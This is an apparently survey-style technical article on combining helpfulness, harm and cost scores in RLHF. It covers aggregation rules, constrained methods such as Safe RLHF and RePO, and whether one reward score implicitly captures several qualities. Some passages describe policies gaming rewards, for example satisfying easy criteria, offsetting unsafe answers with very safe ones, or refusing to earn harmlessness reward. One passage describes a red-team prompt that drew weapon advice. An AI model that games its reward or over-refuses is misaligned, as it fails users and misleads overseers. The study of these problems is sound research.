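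Answer C, which helps but leaves out the address, is a better response than refusing. It might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety on every harm type, so it matches or beats the refusal on every score. The equal split gives C a reward of 0.80, which is still lower than A's. Multiplying helpfulness by the lowest safety score gives C 0.6, more than A or the refusal gets.

A reward equal to the lowest score is sensitive to errors in any single output. If each of 19 outputs wrongly flags a good answer 2 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one output flags it 32 per cent of the time. Training on that reward would push the policy towards over-refusal. The reward also doesn't rise when the policy improves any score except the lowest. A soft minimum reduces both problems by giving low scores more weight without ignoring the rest.

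*FACES* (2026) compares several of these rules on real emotional-support conversations. Each rule selected the 457 candidate answers with the highest reward, about a quarter of the total. Of the answers selected by a linear rule, 2.4 per cent (about 11) were critical failures. The geometric mean, the minimum and a product of three terms selected none. The answers came from a fixed pool, so a policy could not search for new ways to trade one score against another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats that search as a form of reward hacking. Under a weighted sum, a policy can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. One alternative the paper describes is to group criteria and give the group's reward only to answers that meet all of them.

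### Making addition work like "and"

The scores in the example run from 0 to 1, but Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so it makes no sense to multiply them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, supply the missing zero with a reference answer for each quality. They then add up transformed scores:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

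Each $\sigma$ term is the predicted probability that people prefer the answer to the reference on that quality. Adding their logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference on every quality. This assumes that the judgements are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed.

Suppose one answer has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while another has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.45. Each answer's raw scores add up to 4.39. After the transformation, the first answer has a joint probability of 0.81 and the second has 0.45, so with a KL coefficient of 1 the ideal policy is about 1.8 times as likely to produce the first, other things being equal. An answer that already matches the reference on one quality can add at most 0.69 to its reward by improving on that quality,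 while the penalty for falling below the reference has no limit, so strength on one quality offsets only a small weakness on another.

For harmlessness, the researchers used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile score from 64 sampled answers. On HH-RLHF data, policies trained on the transformed sum improved more on helpfulness and harmlessness together than policies trained on the raw sum, at every KL penalty strength they tried. They combined only two scores, so the experiment doesn't show how the sum behaves with many harm types.

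### When the optimiser overrides the weights

Even a sensible reward can lose information during training. Many developers use GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding up several rewards before this step can erase differences between them. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Totals of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and 0.71 after normalisation, and so do totals of 0 and 2, so an answer that satisfies both objectives gets no more credit than one that satisfies a single objective.

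GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them. For example, totals of 0 and 2 become −1.41 and 1.41. This could help with a rare harm. If one answer in a group of eight breaches privacy, it receives a privacy penalty of about 2.5 standard deviations, however small the raw privacy scores are. If no answer in the group breaches privacy, the privacy score contributes nothing.

Liu and colleagues also found that a policy often maximises the easiest reward, whatever its weight. Setting the easy reward to 0 until the policy passed a threshold on the harder one worked better than raising the harder one's weight. The last rule in the table above works this way. Their experiments covered tool use, mathematics and code, where the easy reward was for something like a short answer. In safety training, Bai and colleagues found that refusing is an easy way to earn reward for harmlessness.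 A larger weight on helpfulness may therefore not be enough to prevent over-refusal.

### ENCORE: weights from the spread of ratings

ENCORE, the multi-head reward model with one output for each of ten safety rules, takes its weights from the ratings themselves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, computed the entropy of the ratings that Llama 3 70B gave for each rule, over about 70,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF:

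$$H_k = -\sum_{s} p_k(s)\,\log p_k(s)$$

where $p_k(s)$ is the share of answers with rating $s$. Entropy is 0 if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. They also measured each rule's accuracy, the share of pairs in which the human-preferred answer has the higher rating.

Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on both together. Each figure rests on only ten rules, but the pattern held when the researchers switched to a smaller rating model and when they doubled the number of rules. They therefore set the weights to

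$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2$$

With this $\tau$, the weights differ moderately. If the judge used eleven ratings (0, 0.1, ..., 1), a rule with constant ratings would get about 3.3 times the weight of a rule with evenly spread ratings.

Li and colleagues support the formula with a theorem. Suppose a developer learns the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, starting near zero. If a rule doesn't rate preferred answers higher than rejected ones, its average gradient is close to zero, so its weight stays small. This argument is sound for uninformative rules, but the proof extends it to high-entropy rules by assuming that evenly spread ratings amount to random guessing. A rule could have evenly spread ratings, and therefore maximum entropy, and still rate the preferred answer higher in every pair. The link between entropy and accuracy is therefore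 an empirical finding about these ratings.

ENCORE's three-point lead over equal weighting on RewardBench's safety items comes almost entirely from one category, questions that a model should decline to answer. ENCORE scored 91.9 per cent in that category, and equal weighting scored 79.4. In the other four categories, the two differ by two points or less. On harmless prompts with alarming words, ENCORE scored 72.4 per cent, slightly below the 73.6 of a gating network. Averaging only the five rules with the lowest entropy gave an accuracy of 87.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 for five random rules.

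The paper also reports 83.1 per cent for ENCORE with a different starting model, against 77.7 for equal weights. However, the five category scores listed with the 83.1 total are identical to those that the extended version, *ENCORE* (2025), lists with a total of 87.3 for the five-rule experiment. The same scores on the same test can't have two totals, so at least one row contains an error.

Rarity alone increases a harm type's weight under this scheme. If 1 per cent of answers breach privacy and get 0 while all others get 1, the entropy is only 0.06, close to the minimum. If the other nine rules had an entropy of 1.5 each, privacy would have a weight of 0.19 instead of the 0.10 it would have under equal weighting. But the model may not learn to detect breaches well, because an output that always predicts 1 has a mean squared error of just 0.01 on such data. ENCORE could then give its largest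 weight to an output that hardly changes when an answer breaches privacy.

A harm is more likely to get too little weight when the judge's ratings for it vary widely. The extended version singles out the rule "The response should condemn violence" for its high entropy. Many good answers have no reason to condemn violence, so the rule's wording may be part of the cause and may lower the weight on violence. By contrast, the hate-speech rule only requires that an answer contain no insults based on ethnicity, gender or religion, which most answers satisfy by default. The weights are computed from the whole dataset and stay the same for every prompt, so violence would lose weight even on prompts about planning an attack.

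### Does the choice of rule matter in practice?

An earlier experiment found hardly any difference between rules for combining scores. Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, split preferences into 12 principles, including toxicity, factuality, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of answers on each principle, and Williams trained a separate preference model, the equivalent of a reward model, on each set of labels. The method, called MORLAIF, then combined the models' scores with one of seven rules: a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, a lower quantile, the median or the geometric mean.

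In Williams's experiments, splitting preferences into separate principles helped more than the choice of rule for combining the scores. All the rules tested for accuracy predicted human preferences in HH-RLHF about equally well, and better than a single preference model did. Policies trained with the different rules also beat the single-model policy, and the differences between them were indistinguishable from noise. Crowdworkers preferred the multi-objective version of Llama 2 7B to the single-objective one by a large margin.

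This is consistent with the worked example, where the rules disagree about A and B because A has one disastrous score among excellent ones. Such answers may be rare in a general test set, where an answer that does well on one principle often does well on others, and they would barely affect an average win rate. The policies in the comparison of rules were also versions of GPT-2 medium, a very small model by current standards. To find out whether a rule prevents severe failures, a developer would have to test it on answers that fail on exactly one harm type.

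Separate scores exposed a flaw in the preference data. When Williams fitted the weighted sum to human preferences, the score for avoiding sycophancy got a negative weight, meaning annotators tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers. A developer can set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new labels.

### Keeping objectives apart during policy training

Instead of settling on one reward, developers can train several policies and choose between them later, or combine the objectives at each training step. The simplest approach trains one policy for each set of weights. With ordinary RLHF this means a full reinforcement learning run every time. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-for-All*, made it cheaper with MODPO, an extension of DPO. MODPO trains on preference pairs for one objective, $k$, and brings in the other objectives through reward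 models trained beforehand. Its loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \sum_{j \ne k} w_j\big(r_j(x,y_c) - r_j(x,y_r)\big)\Big]\right)$$

Without the last term and the factor $1/w_k$, this is the DPO loss. The last term is a margin that shifts the target when the rejected answer scores higher on the other objectives. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.5, and the chosen answer is ahead by 1 on helpfulness but behind by 2 on harmlessness. The loss then pulls the difference between the two log-ratio terms towards $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$, so the policy shifts towards the safer answer even though it was labelled less helpful.

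Zhou and colleagues used MODPO to train policies on 10,000 BeaverTails pairs with six different weightings. The resulting front was at least as good as that of weighted-sum RLHF, and each policy took 4.0 GPU hours instead of 13.8. RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, which the researchers attributed to how easily a policy can become harmless by refusing. In theory, MODPO has the same optimal policy as the weighted sum, so high scores on other objectives can still offset a failure on one. The method also scales poorly to long lists of harms. With weights in steps of 0.2, two objectives need six policies, while helpfulness and 19 harm types would need 42,504.

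Gradient balancing trains a single policy and computes a separate gradient for each objective, the direction in which to change the network's weights to improve that objective fastest. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest vector that is a weighted average of these gradients. If its length is zero, no small step improves every objective at once, and training stops. Otherwise, a small step in that direction improves all of them by the same amount. Equal improvement slows down objectives that still have far to go, so *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before averaging. If two gradients are perpendicular and one is three times as long, MGDA improves both objectives equally, while dividing by length improves the objective with the longer gradient three times as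 fast as the other.

The researchers tested their method, GAPO, on Mistral 7B with PKU-SafeRLHF data:

| Training method | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
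| GAPO, dividing by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

GAPO has the best balance, but these scores come from the same models that supplied the training reward, so they could partly reflect reward hacking. GPT-4o, judging different prompts, also rated GAPO well when it divided by length. The policy trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts, yet no other policy in the table dominates it because none is as harmless. Pareto optimality therefore guarantees neither usefulness nor safety, and someone still has to choose a point on the front. A version of GAPO with user-chosen weights beat weighted-sum RLHF in most cases when the weights were fairly even (0.4 and 0.6), and did slightly worse when they were uneven (0.2 and 0.8).

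Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply gradient balancing without a reward model. Their method, RACO, computes a DPO loss for each objective from that objective's own preference pairs. It starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and adds a correction towards objectives that would otherwise lose out. This correction can favour an objective the user cares little about, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at its user-chosen weight. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the cap changes shares of 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.1 and 0.2, so the correction favours harmlessness by two to one instead of nine to one.

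Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with four billion parameters on BeaverTails and compared RACO with two other reward-free methods. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, with instructions to put harmlessness first. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53 and 77 per cent of comparisons across four models. When harmlessness had the larger weight, RACO's win rate fell as low as 43 per cent in some comparisons because it gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. The researchers also proved that RACO settles only at stationary points of the weighted loss, where the gradient is zero. RACO can therefore take a better path through training than a plain weighted sum, but the user's weights still determine where it can settle.

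The safety experiments in MODPO, GAPO and RACO balanced only two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness labels had already merged 14 or more harm types, so a policy could still offset worse answers about privacy with better ones about violence, and this trade-off would not be visible in either objective's gradient.

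## Can safety be set as a limit instead of a weight?

In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. Developers can instead set a limit on harm and train the policy to be as helpful as possible within it. Dai and colleagues brought this approach to RLHF with Safe RLHF in 2023, and later methods mostly change what the limit applies to.

### A cost model with a fixed zero

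Like BeaverTails, Safe RLHF collects a safety label for each answer and separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 69.0 per cent of the helpfulness rankings and 66.5 per cent of the safety rankings, but on only 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall ranking.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train the cost model $C$, whose score rises with the harmfulness of an answer. If $y_h$ is the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_s$ the other, the loss is

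$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_s)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_h\, C(x,y_h)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_s\, C(x,y_s)\big)$$

where $s_h$ and $s_s$ are +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Zero therefore marks a border between safe and unsafe, which the Bradley–Terry loss alone does not provide. Because the safety label pools all harm types, a high cost doesn't show which one caused it.

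### One training update

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le \tau$$

The usual KL penalty still applies. To train with this limit, they turn it into a penalty whose weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, changes during training:

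$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] - \tau\big)$$

In each update, the policy answers a batch of prompts, and the two models score the answers. The policy then shifts towards answers with a high value of

$$\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{1+\lambda}$$

where the division keeps the updates from growing with $\lambda$. Finally, the multiplier changes according to $J$, the recent average cost minus the limit:

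$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\, \lambda\, J$$

Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the harmful answer scores higher, 1.83 to 1.17. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the refusal scores higher, 1.33 to 0.67. If the average cost is 4 above the limit and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.04, one update raises $\lambda$ from 0.5 to about 0.54. $\lambda$ keeps rising while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the cost is below it.

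For any fixed $\lambda$, this is a weighted sum. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy under a limit on average cost is also the best policy for a weighted sum with the right $\lambda$, provided some policy keeps its average cost strictly below the limit. When developers set a limit, they choose how much harm is acceptable, and training finds the weight.

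Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 judged that none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as Safe RLHF did. This may be because adjusting the weight during training helps, or because the best fixed weight lies between the ones they tried.

### Three rounds of training

The team ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current policy and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. In response to one attack, the model refused to name the ideal murder weapon but then discussed knives and guns.

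| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting $\lambda$ | Cost model: correct rankings | Cost model: correct safe/unsafe labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 74.2% | 85.9% |

Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca's answers harmful, but only 2.45 per cent of the final policy's. In human comparisons, the final policy's Elo ratings, which are computed from wins and losses, were 364 points above Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points above for harmlessness.

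The 2.45 per cent is the rate of harmful answers across all harm types combined. If the test prompts were spread evenly over 14 types and all the harmful answers were for one type, about a third of the answers for that type would be harmful.

### Safety compensation

A limit on average cost can hide such a concentration. Suppose 95 per cent of prompts get answers with a cost of −1. The other 5 per cent all concern one harm type, and their answers have a cost of +10. The average is

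$$0.95 \times (-1) + 0.05 \times 10 = -0.45$$

The policy's average cost is below the limit of zero, even though every answer about one harm type is unsafe. $\lambda$ therefore falls, which makes the problem worse. If a harmful answer of this type has a reward of 3 and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, the harmful answer scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.18.

Unsafe answers are least likely to break a limit on average cost when the harm type is rare. With these costs, the policy meets the limit unless the harm type makes up more than 9 per cent of prompts. If it makes up 1 per cent, answers to those prompts could have a cost of +99 without breaking the limit. A stricter limit only partly solves this. The policy in the example breaks a limit of −3, but it could meet that limit by lowering the cost of its safe answers from −1 to −3.7 without changing its unsafe ones.

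Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, named this problem safety compensation and reproduced it in training. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF brought little improvement, and about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the average limit as the standard constrained objective for RLHF and uses a cost model from the Safe RLHF team.

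### Penalising each violation

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose, replaces the cost with its positive part:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda \max\{C(x,y),\, 0\}\big]$$

Safe answers now count as zero, so they can't offset unsafe ones. In the example above, the average of the positive parts is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, and it reaches zero only when no answer has a positive cost. The multiplier grows with this average, up to a cap, and never falls. In practice, the researchers use the answers in each batch with a cost of zero or less to train the policy for helpfulness alone, and use the rest to train it on the weighted combination of reward and cost.

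| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
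| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Alpaca results show safety compensation on real answers, with very safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in the average. Safe RLHF reduced the average cost to −12.50, far below the limit of zero, yet more than 9 per cent of its answers still had a positive cost. RePO's average was only slightly lower, but its share of unsafe answers was less than half that of Safe RLHF. The same cost model was used for training and scoring, so the scores may make both methods look safer than they are. GPT-4o, which judged mostly different prompts, also found RePO safer but still rated more than a quarter of its answers unsafe.

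*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) uses supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and gives every training example its own multiplier. The probability of a refusal must be above one threshold for each harmful prompt and below another for each harmless prompt. On the worst 5 per cent of test examples, the safety constraint averaged 0.09 (lower is better), compared with 0.31 when the limit applied to the average across examples. The model trained with per-example limits refused every held-out harmful prompt from BeaverTails, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5 per cent. With a limit on the average, the win rate fell by 9 per cent for the same refusal rate.

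In a separate experiment on ranking search results, Hounie and colleagues found that tightening an average limit left the largest violations in place. But the multipliers belong to training examples, so a harm type missing from the training data has no multiplier.

### A guarantee with stated confidence

A limit that holds on the training prompts may fail on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with HC-RLHF, which sets some prompts aside for a final safety test. During training, the method adds a safety margin to the average cost, based on how widely costs vary, so that the policy is likely to pass. The test then computes an upper bound on the true average cost from $m$ held-out answers:

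$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of those answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their costs and $t$ depends on the chosen confidence. If $U$ is above the limit, the method returns no policy. The probability of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit is then at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses. This assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

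Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with $\delta$ set to 0.1 and saw no failures. They also tested five limits, from 0 to −12, once each on a larger model. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers in eight safety categories, HC-RLHF did at least as well in each. The percentages reported for this comparison are consistent with only 83 prompts, about ten per category.

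The guarantee covers only the average cost, so it doesn't prevent safety compensation. The policy in the example has an average cost of −0.45 and a standard deviation of 2.4. With 4,000 test prompts and $\delta$ at 0.1, the upper bound on the average is −0.40, and the policy passes easily. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model with the Bradley–Terry loss alone, without the terms that separate safe answers from unsafe ones, so a limit of zero doesn't correspond to a fixed level of safety.

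### Limits on the whole distribution

Another response is to compare all the costs that a policy produces with those of the policy it started from. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, do this with a method called RAD. It works with quantiles: 95 per cent of answers cost no more than the 0.95 quantile. Ideally, the new policy would have a lower cost at every quantile, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. Training uses a looser condition:

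$$\int_0^1 \max\{Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q),\, 0\}\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

where $Q_{\text{ref}}$ and $Q_{\pi}$ are the quantiles of the old and new policies. The integral adds up the improvements and ignores any quantile where the new policy is worse. Suppose the old policy's costs were 2 for 95 per cent of answers and 8 for the rest, and the new policy's are −1 and 10. The improvement is $0.95 \times 3 = 2.85$, so the new policy meets a requirement of 2, although its worst answers have become worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive value doesn't prove dominance.

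Developers can fix this by weighting the quantiles. If all the weight is on the worst 5 per cent of answers, the new policy in this example shows no improvement and fails. The researchers report that RAD gives more harmless answers than Safe RLHF with similar helpfulness, including on HarmBench, a test set from outside the training data. But the quantiles pool all harm types, so if one type's unsafe answers have only moderate costs, they may fall outside the weighted quantiles.

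### Enforcing the limit at inference time

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment*, does not change the policy's weights. It samples several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda C$. To set $\lambda$, the developer samples answers to a small set of calibration prompts and searches for the value that brings the average cost to the limit. The search is quick because raising $\lambda$ never raises the average cost. The developer can therefore change the limit without retraining.

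Chittepu and colleagues found a value of 0.6 for Llama 3.2 3B. Smaller values led to violations of the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF still had the best balance of the methods they compared. Selection also requires at least one safe answer among the samples. If the model answers harmfully 95 per cent of the time on some harm type, eight samples include a safe answer only 34 per cent of the time.

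LARA also limits the average, so it too allows safety compensation. Its calibration is also sensitive to the choice of prompts. If a harm type is rarer in the calibration set than in use, the chosen $\lambda$ may be too low.

### A separate limit for each harm type

None of these methods sets a limit for each harm type, although constrained reinforcement learning, the framework behind Safe RLHF, allows any number of cost functions, each with its own limit. Agnihotri's 2025 dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, presents a method for language models that maximises one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. Agnihotri also warns that Lagrangian methods often enforce limits weakly or oscillate. Using more multipliers could make this worse.

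Training a separate cost model for each harm type would not be enough. A privacy cost model might give −1 to the 95 per cent of answers that have nothing to do with privacy and +10 to the rest, and the average would again be −0.45. The average has to cover only the prompts that concern the harm type $j$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y) \mid x \text{ concerns type } j\big] \le \tau_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

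In the example, this average is +10, so the policy breaks the limit. Developers could then use a single cost model, with a separate running average and multiplier for each group of prompts. They would need to label prompts by harm type, which takes less work than collecting new rankings for each type. But grouping by prompt would miss harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, such as an answer that reveals an address nobody asked for.

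Rare types would also give a noisy signal. In a batch of 128 prompts, the size Peng and colleagues used, a type that makes up 1 per cent of prompts appears about once, and 28 per cent of batches don't contain it. Developers would have to choose 14 or 19 limits and tune as many multipliers. If one limit is too strict, its multiplier keeps rising until the policy refuses every prompt of that type, including questions such as whether it's safe to eat 4,000 milligrams of salt.

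A statistical guarantee for each harm type would need far more test prompts. If a developer ran 14 independent tests, each with a 10 per cent risk of passing a bad policy, the risk of at least one such error could reach 77 per cent. Keeping the total risk at 10 per cent would take about 3.7 times as many prompts per type as a single test with the same margin of error. If the single test used 4,000 prompts, testing all 14 types would take about 200,000.

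### When the cost model is wrong

All these limits apply to the learned cost, which may differ from the actual harm. Suppose the cost model gives harmful answers of one type a cost of −1. RePO then doesn't penalise them, HC-RLHF's test counts them as safe, and RAD doesn't count them among the worst costs. LARA selects them whenever they are more helpful than the alternatives. Even a separate limit for that harm type would appear to hold.

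A cost model can have high overall accuracy and still misjudge one type of harm. Dai and colleagues trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds, and it classified 85.8 per cent of test answers correctly. If one harm type made up 5 per cent of those answers, the model could misclassify every answer of that type, and these would account for only about a third of its errors. Peng and colleagues did not use their cost model on test prompts from other datasets because they doubted it would be accurate on them.

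A lower learned cost doesn't always come with better harmlessness ratings from another judge. When Chittepu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ in LARA, the cost scores changed clearly, but GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings of the selected answers hardly did. They attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. The cost model may also be responding to differences that matter little for safety.

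Human annotators can check the policy's answers without relying on the cost model. If they examine 300 randomly chosen answers about one harm type and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful answers is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, assuming their labels are correct. Checking 14 types this way would take 4,200 labels, a small fraction of the number in BeaverTails. The result holds only for prompts like those sampled, and developers who retrain the policy after finding failures need a new sample.

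## What does it mean for one score to capture several dimensions implicitly?

Many reward models output a single score and have no separate cost model, yet some of them do well on safety, including the NVIDIA model trained only on helpfulness ratings. Saying that such a score captures safety implicitly can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### Ranking, decodability and sensitivity

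Saying that one score implicitly captures respect for privacy can mean three things. The weakest claim, about ranking, is that when one answer breaches privacy and the other doesn't, the safe one usually scores higher. A set of labelled pairs is enough to test this. The decodability claim is that a probe trained on the model's hidden state can identify which answers breach privacy. The sensitivity claim is that adding a breach to an answer, with no other change, lowers its score.

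A reward model can rank answers correctly, and a probe can decode a dimension from its hidden state, even if the score is not sensitive to that dimension. Suppose the hidden state has only two components: the first is 1 if the answer complies with a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the answer contains a stranger's address and 0 otherwise. The output layer gives them weights of −3 and 0. In a test set where every bad answer complies and includes an address, and every good answer refuses, the bad answers score −3 and the good ones 0, so the ranking is perfect. A probe can also read the address from the second component without error. But adding an address to the answer to a harmless question leaves the score at 0.

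A hidden state can hold much more information than the score uses. If it has 4,096 components, the output layer computes the score from one direction, and changes along the 4,095 perpendicular directions don't affect it. Networks also store information that their task doesn't require. For example, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found linguistic properties in sentence models that could do their task without them.

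Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a probe relies on also influence the answers of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. They split the model's hidden states into thousands of simpler features, then ranked these by their alignment with a probe for truth and, separately, by their influence on the model's true-or-false answers. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. Removing features that were high on both lists changed between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite in image models that count objects, where some parts of the network changed the count although probes recovered little from them.

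Testing sensitivity therefore requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the hidden state and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this with activation patching, which copies part of the hidden state from one input to another to see whether that part is enough to shift the output. Measuring how much each component of a reward model adds to the score is no substitute for intervening. *reward-lens* compared such measurements with the effect of swapping components between the better and the worse answer, and found an average rank correlation of −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

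Developers can also edit the answer itself. *RATE* (2024) does this with a language model that is asked to change one attribute at a time, but the rewrites change other things too. Suppose a privacy breach lowers the score by 1.0, but rewritten text scores 0.4 higher because it is more polished. If the original answer scores 2.0, a rewrite that inserts an address scores 1.4, and the breach seems to lower the score by only 0.6. *RATE* then has the model rewrite that version to remove the address. The second rewrite scores 2.4, and comparing it with the first gives the correct difference of 1.0.

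In DPO, "implicit reward" has a different meaning and refers to the scaled log-ratio between the policy and its starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, under mild assumptions, this log-ratio can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The implicit reward can therefore depend on one quality or many, so developers have to test which qualities it is sensitive to, as they would with any other score.

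### When every labeller adds up the same qualities

One score can capture many dimensions if all the labellers weigh them in the same way. Suppose each labeller judges an answer by a total utility

$$U(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\, u_k(x,y)$$

where $u_k$ is the answer's quality on dimension $k$ and $v_k$ is the weight of that dimension. Labellers are not perfectly consistent, so they prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $p = \sigma\big(U(x,a) - U(x,b)\big)$. If the reward model puts a gap of $\Delta$ between the two scores, its average Bradley–Terry loss on this pair is

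$$L(\Delta) = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - p$$

The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, so $\sigma(\Delta) = p$ and the gap equals the difference in total utility. If this holds for every pair of answers to a prompt, then

$$r(x,y) = U(x,y) + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is a constant for that prompt. The score contains every dimension with the weight that labellers give it, although no label ever named a dimension. It is also sensitive to each of them: one more unit of $u_k$ raises the score by $v_k$.

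*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version. The expected loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the predicted ones. Training with unlimited data therefore recovers the true probabilities if some set of scores can produce them, and finds the closest fit otherwise. The guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that the dataset compares. If no chain of comparisons links a privacy breach to the other answers, the data don't determine how far below those answers the breach should score.

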